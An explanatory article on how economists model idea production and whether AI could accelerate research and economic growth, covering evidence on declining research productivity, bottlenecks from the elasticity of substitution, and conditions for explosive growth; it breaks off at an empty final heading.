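# How economists model whether AI will speed up research and the growth of ideas

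## How do economists model the making of ideas, and are ideas getting harder to find?

Growth economics studies why incomes rise over decades and centuries. Most of its models attribute the rise to new ideas, meaning designs, methods, software and anything else that lets people make more from the same labour and equipment. Since about 1990, economists have treated ideas as a product that researchers make using equipment and earlier discoveries. An equation called the idea production function gives the yearly output of ideas. AI systems can now do some of a researcher's work, so economists use the same equation to study how much growth the extra research would bring. Much of the answer depends on how quickly research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, which economists were already debating before they added AI.

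Ideas matter so much in these models because everyone can use the same one at once. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay on the dispute, illustrates this with a car factory. A firm that builds an exact copy of its factory, with as many workers and machines again, should get twice as many cars without needing a second design. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for building a theory of growth on it. If doubling the workers and machines doubles output, then doubling the stock of ideas as well must more than double it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. Nobody can count that stock directly, so for a whole economy, economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a stand-in.

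### The idea production function

The version that most economists now use goes back to Romer's model of 1990 and a revision by Charles Jones in 1995:

new ideas per year = c × S^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort (the effective number of researchers) and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas; at lower values, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. When φ = 0, a researcher finds the same number of ideas a year regardless of the stock, and when φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder.

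Growth is a percentage, so the next step is to divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Romer set λ and φ to 1. The last term then disappears, and a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a fixed rate for ever. A government that permanently enlarged the research workforce would permanently raise growth. Jones objected that the United States had enlarged its research workforce enormously and growth had not accelerated. He proposed a φ below 1, which makes the last term shrink as A rises. Growth then stays steady only if research effort rises fast enough to make up for the shrinkage, which happens when λ times the growth of S equals (1 − φ) times the growth of A. Rearranged:

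steady growth of A = λ × (growth of S) / (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and φ = −2, then 1 − φ is 3, and research effort that grows by 3% a year yields 1% annual growth in ideas. Suppose the country suddenly doubles its research effort, which then continues to grow by 3% a year. Growth in ideas jumps to 2%. But the additional ideas make further ones harder to find, so growth falls to about 1.6% after ten years and 1.3% after 23, and eventually returns to 1%. The stock of ideas ends up 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as large as it would otherwise have been. A tenfold increase in effort raises growth to 10%, which falls to 3% within a decade, and eventually leaves the stock about 2.15 times as large. Economists call such a gain a level effect, meaning that people are permanently richer but the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

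In this model, growth lasts only if research effort keeps rising. A country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research forever, so population growth determines the long-run growth rate, unless something other than people can do the research. Economists call these semi-endogenous growth models.

### What the measurements show

The best-known empirical test of whether φ is below 1 is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the researchers are improving, divided by research effort. Under Romer's assumption, this ratio should stay constant.

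Research effort is measured as spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Wages rise with productivity, so research spending would climb even if the number of researchers stayed fixed. Without this adjustment, research productivity would seem to fall even if φ were exactly 1. The method also partly accounts for talent. If firms hire less able researchers as they expand, and pay them less, those researchers add less to measured effort.

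Computer chips are the clearest example of falling research productivity. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and this growth rate of roughly 35% a year has held since the early 1970s. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research effort of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and found that it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Because growth stayed steady while effort rose, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The fall is smaller, a factor of 8, under a narrower count that weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. Undercounting early research would exaggerate the decline, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues included early firms that are now less well known, such as Fairchild; Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the 1971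 total.

American crop yields show a similar but noisier pattern. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans and sixfold for wheat. Cotton is the study's one exception, since its research productivity rose slightly when research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. Yields are a crude measure of farming technology, but an essay in an OECD volume finds that broader measures for American agriculture also slowed, and that changes in climate or pests do not easily explain the slowdown.

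Economists measure medical progress in absolute amounts rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years per decade. Drug companies' research effort grew ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The figure had risen in the decade before this decline, so research in a field can apparently get easier before it gets harder.

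For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has, if anything, slowed. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

These measurements also give estimates of φ. With λ = 1, research productivity equals c × A^(φ − 1), so 1 − φ is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A grows. For chips, that is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so φ is about 0.8.

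| What researchers improve | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Years to halve | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | −2.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | −6.2 |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | −5.8 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | −1.5 |
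| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | no estimate |
| Heart disease deaths (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | no estimate |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | −0.1 |

Research productivity fell faster in chip making than in the economy as a whole, yet φ for chips is much closer to 1. Productivity fell so fast because chip firms expanded research faster than almost anyone else, and so ran through the available ideas faster. Because of the difference in φ, a one-off doubling of research effort would eventually give chip makers five extra doublings of density, or ten years' worth of Moore's law, while the same doubling across the economy would raise TFP by about 23%. Some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure, since a chip's transistor count rises far faster than its usefulness.

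The value of λ is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues note that economists have no consensus on it, and when they repeat the exercise with λ = 3/4, the economy-wide decline in research productivity is 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem, because the steady-growth formula depends on λ and φ only through the ratio λ / (1 − φ), and a lower λ mostly comes with a higher φ, which helps offset its effect on the ratio.

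National research productivity could fall even if research productivity for each product stayed constant. In the late 1990s several economists, including Peter Howitt, suggested that because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, the growing number of researchers may be spread across more products, with the number working on each one unchanged. The case studies, including those of corn and transistors, count against this explanation because research effort rose sharply within single products. Case studies may be unrepresentative, so the study also covered American listed firms. Among the 469 firms with data spanning three decades, research productivity measured by sales fell about ninefold on average and rose at only 12% of firms. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the firm-level analysis for China and Germany and also found declines.

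### Easy finds and long apprenticeships

Economists offer two main reasons for a low φ. One is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the hard ones. The other is the burden of knowledge, a phrase from a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones (a different Jones). He showed that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams were getting larger. He argued that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so researchers start later and need more colleagues to cover what no one person can master.

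The burden of knowledge and the depletion of easy discoveries both lower φ, so they look the same in the equation. An AI system that has absorbed a whole literature might lighten the burden of knowledge, but it cannot restore easy discoveries that people have already made. No one has separated the two causes' shares of the measured decline in a way that would show how much AI could help.

Some of the decline may be unrelated to φ. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have turned to defensive research, which protects their market position without improving much, and that public funding of basic research has shrunk relative to the American economy. Policy could reverse either trend.

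### Is it ideas that have become scarce?

The arithmetic of falling research productivity is hard to fault, and most critics instead question what the numbers represent, starting with the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas in percentages, so a constant flow of ideas means constant percentage growth. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. *Should-Read*, a blog note from Equitable Growth, questions this benchmark. If each researcher added the same absolute amount to productivity every year, percentage growth per researcher would still fall because the base keeps growing.

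This objection is strong for chips, because at φ = 0.8 a chip researcher today adds far more transistors a year than one did in 1971. But it doesn't hold for the economy as a whole. TFP has risen only perhaps three- or fourfold since the 1930s, so the yearly gain per researcher has fallen more than tenfold even in absolute terms.

A second criticism concerns who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that research drew the people best suited to it when it was a small profession, and that less suited people joined as it grew. They infer from earnings data that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially. Dividing spending by a wage was meant to correct for this, but the wage used is that of college-educated men in general, whose own average ability may have changed as more people went to college. The distinction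 matters for forecasts because average ability stops falling once the research share of the workforce stops rising, whereas a low φ is permanent. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that allowing for selection nearly doubles the long-run growth that a semi-endogenous model predicts, which amounts to nearly doubling λ / (1 − φ) but still leaves φ below 1.

The most far-reaching challenge is to the use of productivity growth as a measure of ideas. TFP growth is the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. A better seed raises TFP only if farmers plant it. As Asterisk points out, if farmers never hear of the new seeds, or think them too risky, yields stagnate however good the research was.

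In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026; first version 2025) therefore examined separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records on nearly all private American employers from 1977 onwards.

They found no deterioration in the first link. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about one and a half times their initial level. Within a given firm, doubling R&D was associated with roughly 20% more patents in the late 1970s and roughly 40% more by the mid-2010s. They also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their initial level. Among listed firms alone, however, ordinary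 patents per dollar fell. This is a problem for Bloom and colleagues because their firm-level evidence comes from listed firms, while patenting has moved towards companies that such samples miss.

Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms keep some inventions secret and the patent office changes its practices. Patent counts also bear on a somewhat different question from the one Bloom and colleagues asked. If φ were 1, patents per researcher should have grown in step with the stock of ideas, so a rise of one half over four decades is compatible with a φ well below 1. The rise is much harder to reconcile with a φ of −2, under which patents per researcher should have fallen, at least if a patent today represents as much of an idea as one did in 1977.

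The second link, between patents and sales per worker, did not weaken either. In the first years of the data, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster saw its sales per worker grow about 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. These are associations, and thriving firms may patent more and sell more for some other reason. The part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents did weaken. It rose until the early 1990s, then declined, and by the end of the period was near its level of the late 1970s.

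Fort and colleagues do not claim to know why, but they suspect that ideas now spill over less between firms, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting rivals out. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, report compatible findings for American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The effect of a firm's R&D on its own productivity rose sharply, but R&D also seems to have become obsolete faster, and technological rivalry intensified. Some of what firms gain from research may therefore come from their rivals' losses. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms' productivity was growing about as fast as before while the less productive firms gained market share.

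The two readings lead to different expectations for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more or better researchers, which AI could supply in large numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, many new AI-made ideas would probably still help the firms that own them, but the rest of the economy would gain much less as long as rivals cannot copy the ideas and better firms cannot win customers from worse ones. Ideas are nonrival, so everyone could use the same one at once, but evidence from the past few decades gives some reason to doubt that this will happen.

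## How do the models bring AI into research?

The idea production function contains researchers and past ideas but no AI, so economists must decide how to add it. In some models, AI helps human researchers choose what to try next. In others, it takes over part of the research. Long-run growth usually still depends on the number of human researchers in the first approach, whereas in the second, the machines doing research can multiply as the economy grows.

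### AI as a guide to search

Many new ideas are combinations of old ones. Thomas Edison's plan for lighting homes, for example, joined the electric bulb to the existing idea of a gas distribution network. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, build on this view of invention, which the economist Martin Weitzman had put into a growth model in 1998. A researcher who can draw on k ideas can combine them in 2^k ways. Ten ideas give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, nearly all of them worthless. One researcher's yearly discoveries are proportional to

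(Z^θ − 1) / θ

where Z is the number of combinations and θ (theta) is the power to search them. When Z is large, θ is roughly the percentage by which discoveries rise when the number of combinations rises by 1%. For ten ideas, the formula gives about 6.9 as θ approaches 0, 10 at θ = 0.1 and 15 at θ = 0.2.

The gap widens as researchers know more. With θ near 0, a researcher with 100 ideas makes about 69 discoveries, ten times as many as one with ten ideas. With θ = 0.1, the researcher with 100 ideas makes more than 10,000. Good search also makes teamwork more valuable. At θ = 0.1, two researchers who each know ten different things make 20 discoveries in total if they work apart and 30 if they work together. At θ near 0, they gain nothing by pooling their knowledge.

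Each researcher can use A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000. The share of ideas each researcher can use shrinks as the stock grows, which is Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge. When θ is close to 0, the combined output of all researchers follows the standard idea production function, and long-run growth is again λ × (growth of S) / (1 − φ). A tool that finds the relevant papers raises φ, which permanently raises growth. If λ = 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases growth from 2% to 2.5%.

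This result is hard to reconcile with the measurements. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of roughly −2 for the American economy, and in this model a negative φ would mean that each researcher can use fewer ideas, in absolute terms, as knowledge grows. The measured φ presumably also reflects the depletion of easy discoveries. Tools that filter knowledge can also do harm. In the model that Mi, Xie and colleagues present in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2026), AI condenses knowledge for researchers but discards some information that would have been valuable later. When researchers have a moderate amount of condensed knowledge, faster AI progress lowers research productivity, although it still raises long-run growth.

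Other tools raise θ. Atomwise, a drug-discovery company, uses deep learning to predict which of a vast number of molecules are worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues assume that growing complexity eventually pushes θ back towards 0 as the stock of ideas grows and the combinations multiply. A better search tool then gives growth only a temporary boost. This result requires θ to fall about as fast as the number of reachable ideas rises. If θ falls more slowly, discoveries rise more than in proportion to those ideas. If θ instead stays even slightly above 0, growth eventually rises without limit, because discoveries increase exponentially with the number of reachable ideas and so rise faster than the stock itself.

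The temporary boost is therefore an assumption, not a finding. Agrawal and colleagues make it partly because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) later remark in *AI in Science* that explosive growth is trivially easy to produce in models of combinatorial search, and they deliberately consider only changes in a steady growth rate. They would call even a rise from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

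Researchers must also test what they find. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a drug company that ranks molecules by their predicted chance of success and tests them in that order. The company stops when a molecule succeeds or when the next one's chances no longer justify the cost of a test. Better predictions move good candidates up the list, and under suitable conditions the company succeeds more often, with fewer tests and higher profit. But it may not realise these gains unless it also invests in testing. Faster tests help most when a laboratory runs them one after another, because it can stop as soon as something works. This is part of the case for "self-driving labs", in which an AI system proposes a candidate, a robot tests it and the AI learns from the result.

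*AI in Science* extends the chain to four stages: posing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Research productivity is the product of a team's productivity at each stage, so a weak stage lowers the total. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that human judgment remains indispensable at some stages, over a horizon of about ten years. Their formula makes weak stages less limiting than their discussion of bottlenecks suggests, because a tenfold better design tool would raise research productivity tenfold even if testing never improved.

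### AI as a worker

Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones (who revised Romer's model) and Benjamin Jones (who studied the burden of knowledge) presented the best-known model of AI as a worker in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). The model divides research into many tasks, each done by either people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is central to the model and describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

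Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, analysing data and running experiments. AI multiplies the amount of analysis, while the number of experiments stays the same. Research output, compared with its starting level, then rises as follows:

| σ | Ten times the analysis | A hundred times the analysis | Unlimited analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
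| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite analysis only doubles output, because experiments become the bottleneck. For every σ below 1, more analysis can raise output only up to a limit, which depends on σ. When σ is above 1, laboratories could produce something without any experiments.

At σ = 0.5, when analysis becomes ten times as plentiful, its price falls so far that its share of the value of research drops from half to 9%, and experiments account for the other 91%. William Baumol described this pattern for whole economies in 1967, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing raised their productivity quickly and shrank as shares of GDP, while the share of services, which improved slowly, grew. An economy's growth therefore comes to depend on what is essential but hard to improve.

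Now let machines take over a share β of all research tasks. If σ is below 1 and machines are plentiful, human researchers are the scarce input, and with λ = 1

effective research effort = S / (1 − β)^(1 / (1 − σ))

With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, effort rises fourfold. Researchers have twice as much time for each task left to them, and the unlimited supply of the automated half doubles output again, as in the table. A one-off wave of automation has a level effect, because the increase happens only once. If φ = −2, the stock of ideas ends up about 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 4), and growth returns to its old rate.

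Steady automation, by contrast, can replace population growth as the source of lasting growth, for as long as it continues at the same pace. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. People would still do half of today's tasks after about 35 years and a quarter after 70, and they would always have some left. At σ = 0.5, each year's automation raises effective research effort by about 4%. With φ = −2, the stock of ideas then grows by 4% / 3, or about 1.3% a year, with a constant number of researchers. If the number of researchers also grew by 3% a year, the stock of ideas would grow by 2.3% a year, compared with 1% without automation. These results are sensitive to σ. The same 2% a year adds about 0.8 points to growth at σ = 0.2 and 3.3 points at σ = 0.8.

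All this requires the machines' contribution to grow faster than people's, by more than 4% a year if σ = 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant. In the simplest version of the model, where people make goods with ideas and labour alone, the stock of machines grows only as fast as output. That is too slow at φ = −2, so machines would become the scarce input and growth would eventually fade. The 1.3% therefore requires the number or quality of research machines to grow considerably faster than the economy.

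Aghion and colleagues regard σ below 1 as the natural case, partly because of what their model implies at higher values. At σ = 1, a single wave of automation permanently raises growth because it increases the importance of machines, which an economy can accumulate. Above 1, people are not essential to research, and ordinary investment in machines produces runaway growth even with no further automation.

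### When does growth explode?

Economists call it a growth explosion when growth rates rise without limit or, in the stronger form, when output becomes infinite at a finite date. No economy could produce infinite output, so the stronger result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if φ in the idea production function is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this condition self-sustaining acceleration and reports that past estimates for both traditional industries and AI software fall short of it unless additional feedback loops contribute.

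Full automation of research adds such a loop. New ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in more research machines, and the machines find more ideas. Research effort now grows along with the stock of ideas, so φ need only be above 0 for the growth of ideas to speed up. If φ is 0.5, ideas initially grow by 2% a year, and the number of machines rises in proportion to ideas, then the stock of ideas doubles in 29 years, again in another 21, and again in another 15. It becomes infinite 100 years from the start. If φ were 0, the growth rate would be constant, and if φ were below 0, it would fall.

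The threshold of 0 assumes that ordinary goods need no machines. Aghion and colleagues also give a more general condition for σ = 1, under which an explosion can happen even before automation is complete:

[a / (1 − α)] × [β / (1 − φ)] > 1

Here a is the exponent on ideas in the production of goods (at a = 1, 1% more ideas yield 1% more goods from the same labour and machines), and α and β are the shares of goods tasks and research tasks that are automated. The left bracket is the percentage by which 1% more ideas eventually raises the stock of machines, and the right bracket is the percentage by which 1% more machines eventually raises the stock of ideas. If the product of the two is above 1, each trip round the loop from ideas to machines and back brings a larger gain than the last.

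With a = 1, φ = −2 and α = 1/3, the left bracket is 1.5. Even if machines do all research (β = 1), the right bracket is only 1/3 and the product is 0.5. The economy would get richer, but growth would not explode. Explosive growth would require either a φ above −0.5 or machines doing more than two-thirds of the tasks in ordinary production.

The φ of 0.8 estimated for computer chips refers to transistor counts, so using it also requires a much smaller a. Changing φ alone would greatly change the answer, because automating 14% of research tasks would then be enough. The smaller a undoes at least part of that effect.

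In the formula, the share β can never exceed 1, so automating research can raise the right bracket only so far. Automating production can raise the left bracket without limit as α approaches 1, because machines then make nearly everything, including more machines. In their review of such models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek similarly find that automating production alone would dramatically speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

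The condition holds, but its published proof contained a mistake. In an annotated copy of the chapter, Charles Jones marks the last step of the proof as wrong and credits Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. He also links to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he describes as elegant.

However, it treats all research in the economy as one kind. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which advances in one help the others. They combine this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so a sector may still take part in an explosion even if its own φ is too low to produce one alone.

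### Reasons it might not happen

Aghion and colleagues raise several objections to their own cases of explosive growth. The most direct is that machines may never learn to do some essential task. If σ is below 1, people then remain the bottleneck, and growth cannot explode as long as they keep a fixed share of the tasks, though it may still be faster than before.

Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either, because new ideas may get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare researchers to fishermen. AI may help them by relieving the burden of knowledge, but "it would not change what is in the pond". The same limit could apply when an AI system tries to improve itself.

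Natural laws could hold back even a superintelligent system. Computers do roughly 10^11 times as many calculations per second as they did in the 1940s, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power plants have improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits their efficiency. If thinking becomes free while some essential physical process barely improves, the table's first row applies to output. Aghion and colleagues show that an explosion in intelligence leads to an explosion in output if a superintelligence's discoveries keep raising productivity in physical tasks, but a fixed ceiling on that productivity prevents this.

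Firms may also lose the incentive to innovate. They pay for research because a successful product earns profits until a better one displaces it. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that need a step by machines followed by a step by people. If AI makes the machine step instantaneous, each product becomes obsolete almost as soon as it appears. Firms then no longer find it worthwhile to pay human researchers to complete the next one, and growth tapers off.

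Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a milder version of this effect, in which firms change the kind of research they do. A firm can combine closely related ideas, which is safe but brings small advances, or distant ones, which fails more often but brings larger advances. AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, and at first firms attempt more of these combinations. But AI also helps their rivals, and under some conditions, once it does enough of the research, the threat of being quickly displaced pushes firms back towards combining closely related ideas. Growth can still rise, because the small advances come more often, or it can rise and then fall.

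In Joshua Gans's models, which Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, the sequence is the opposite. Modest AI favours incremental work, and only very capable AI makes novel research attractive. The early evidence is also mixed. Hao and colleagues studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%. But Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold2, the AI system that predicts protein structures, drew basic research towards proteins with previously unknown structures.

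## How much faster could research go if some tasks stay slow?

In the two-task example above, unlimited data analysis only doubled research output at σ = 0.5, because the number of experiments stayed the same. Actual research has many tasks. Machines already do some of them, and a laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another. Two recent models include these features, one for a single field of research and the other for the whole American economy.

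### What limits a single field

Benjamin Jones (2025) says in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that any forecast of how much AI will speed up a field needs three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at those tasks for the money, and the strength of the bottlenecks. He expresses bottleneck strength as a parameter whose typical value is −1. Since σ = 1/(1 − parameter), this corresponds to σ = 0.5.

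About two-thirds of research spending goes on people. In most of his examples, Jones treats the other third as spending on machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the machines become infinitely good at everything they now do. The laboratory can then spend almost nothing on them, so it moves the money to people and gets 1.5 times as much human work. The unlimited machine work raises output by another factor of 1.5, so research goes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, both factors fall to 1.2, and research goes 1.44 times as fast.

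AI can also take over tasks from people. If m is the machines' share of spending and h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, the highest possible speed-up is

[1 / (h × (1 − m))]^(1 / (1 − σ))

With m at one-third, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
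| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 75% | 13 | 36 | 216 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

Research would reach these ceilings only if machines were infinitely productive. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over about half of the human tasks. With 60% of them automated, a tenfold speed-up would require machines roughly 100 times as productive as today's, and with 80% automated, roughly ten times. Widening the range of tasks AI can do therefore speeds up research more than making AI better at the tasks it already does. Jones applies this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of these geniuses would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of its human tasks required someone to be in the laboratory.

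The table also assumes that every research machine improves without limit. If AI doesn't improve half of them, such as telescopes and centrifuges, the ceiling at 90% automation falls from 225 to about 18.

These are also initial speed-ups, which fade if φ is below 1. At φ = −2, even a tenfold speed-up eventually leaves the stock of ideas only 2.15 times as large as it would otherwise have been. There may be a second bottleneck, because an economy needs progress in many fields at once. A person cured of cancer may still die of heart disease. But Jones points out that much smaller gains would be important. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

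### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The table's columns differ so much that σ matters as much as AI's abilities do. The most direct estimate of σ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who examined how research results varied with the people who took part. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, σ was always below 1, with a median of about 0.5.

Benjamin Jones acknowledges that this study varied people rather than machines, but thinks the same principles apply. That is a considerable leap, because even if a brilliant co-author is a poor substitute for a competent one with different skills, we can infer little from that about whether a million cheap simulations can replace an experiment.

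For work that goes through a fixed sequence of steps, σ = 0.5 follows from adding up the time each step takes. If analysis and experiments each take half the time, even instant analysis would only double the overall speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It fits a drug trial better than it fits a laboratory that can skip steps or run them at the same time.

Jones also argues from experience that σ is below 1. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. If σ were 1 or more, such improvements should have brought enormous gains. The example is much weaker evidence for any particular value below 1. Suppose matrix inversion and similar calculations once took 5% of research spending and then became free. Research would go 11% faster at σ = 0.5 and 67% faster at σ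 = 0.9, and people could easily overlook either speedup in a field as hard to measure as economics.

### The same argument for the whole economy

In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti first estimate how much past growth depended on automation. They divide productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (machines' edge)

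The baseline includes people getting better at given tasks and anything that raises productivity on all tasks. The edge is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, that alone should have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year. This leaves baseline growth of at most −0.1% a year, so nearly all the growth came from machines, whose productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

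Jones and Tonetti then suppose that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but that machines had kept improving at their existing tasks. Those tasks would have become so cheap that machines' share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would then have added almost nothing, and at least 87% of TFP growth after 1950 would have disappeared. The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses, although firms would presumably have had less reason to improve them. The share of growth attributed to automation also depends on how automation is defined. Replacing a person with a machine adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes from the machine's later improvement. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave that February,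 puts automation's contribution at around half.

The 1.7% figure comes from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how automated each task was in various years. The tool estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 80% by 2023. The two economists call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the machines' minimum edge falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the guaranteed loss from freezing automation nearly disappears. The choice of σ matters less, since the loss is still at least 57% at σ = 0.1.

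Their simulations of the future add the feedback loop between ideas and machines, and let new ideas speed up automation. With φ = −2, λ = 1 and automation continuing as it has in private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

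In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the machines' advantage was 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The strength of the feedback explains the contrast. In the computer-like economy, a 1% rise in total output eventually brings a further rise of about 2%, so each rise leads to a larger one. In the other simulation, the further rise is 0.95%, just below the 1% threshold for explosive growth. Small changes to the inputs would therefore determine whether growth eventually explodes, but would have little effect over the next few decades.

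These figures come from a March 2026 draft, and some have since changed. Charles Jones's slides from a May talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show slightly faster growth than the draft if past patterns continue. In the computer-like case, growth now reaches 13% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti issued another version in November 2026.

They also calculate a smaller one-off gain than Benjamin Jones does. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of costs, they find that output would be 1.5 times as high at σ = 0.5, whereas he finds that research would go 2.25 times as fast. His figure is higher because he assumes the money saved goes to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by another 1.5. That assumption is reasonable for one laboratory, which can hire more people at the going wage, but less so if every laboratory tries to hire the same people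 at once.

An economy cannot hire more people than it has, but workers replaced by AI can move to other tasks. This makes a large difference to one of Charles Jones's results. He calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, GDP would rise by only 19%, as reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). That corresponds to σ = 0.2, with the replaced workers producing nothing elsewhere. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would instead rise to about 2.4 times its old level. The actual gain would depend on how many of them could make such a move, for example from accountant to electrician.

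### Will the last human tasks stay slow?

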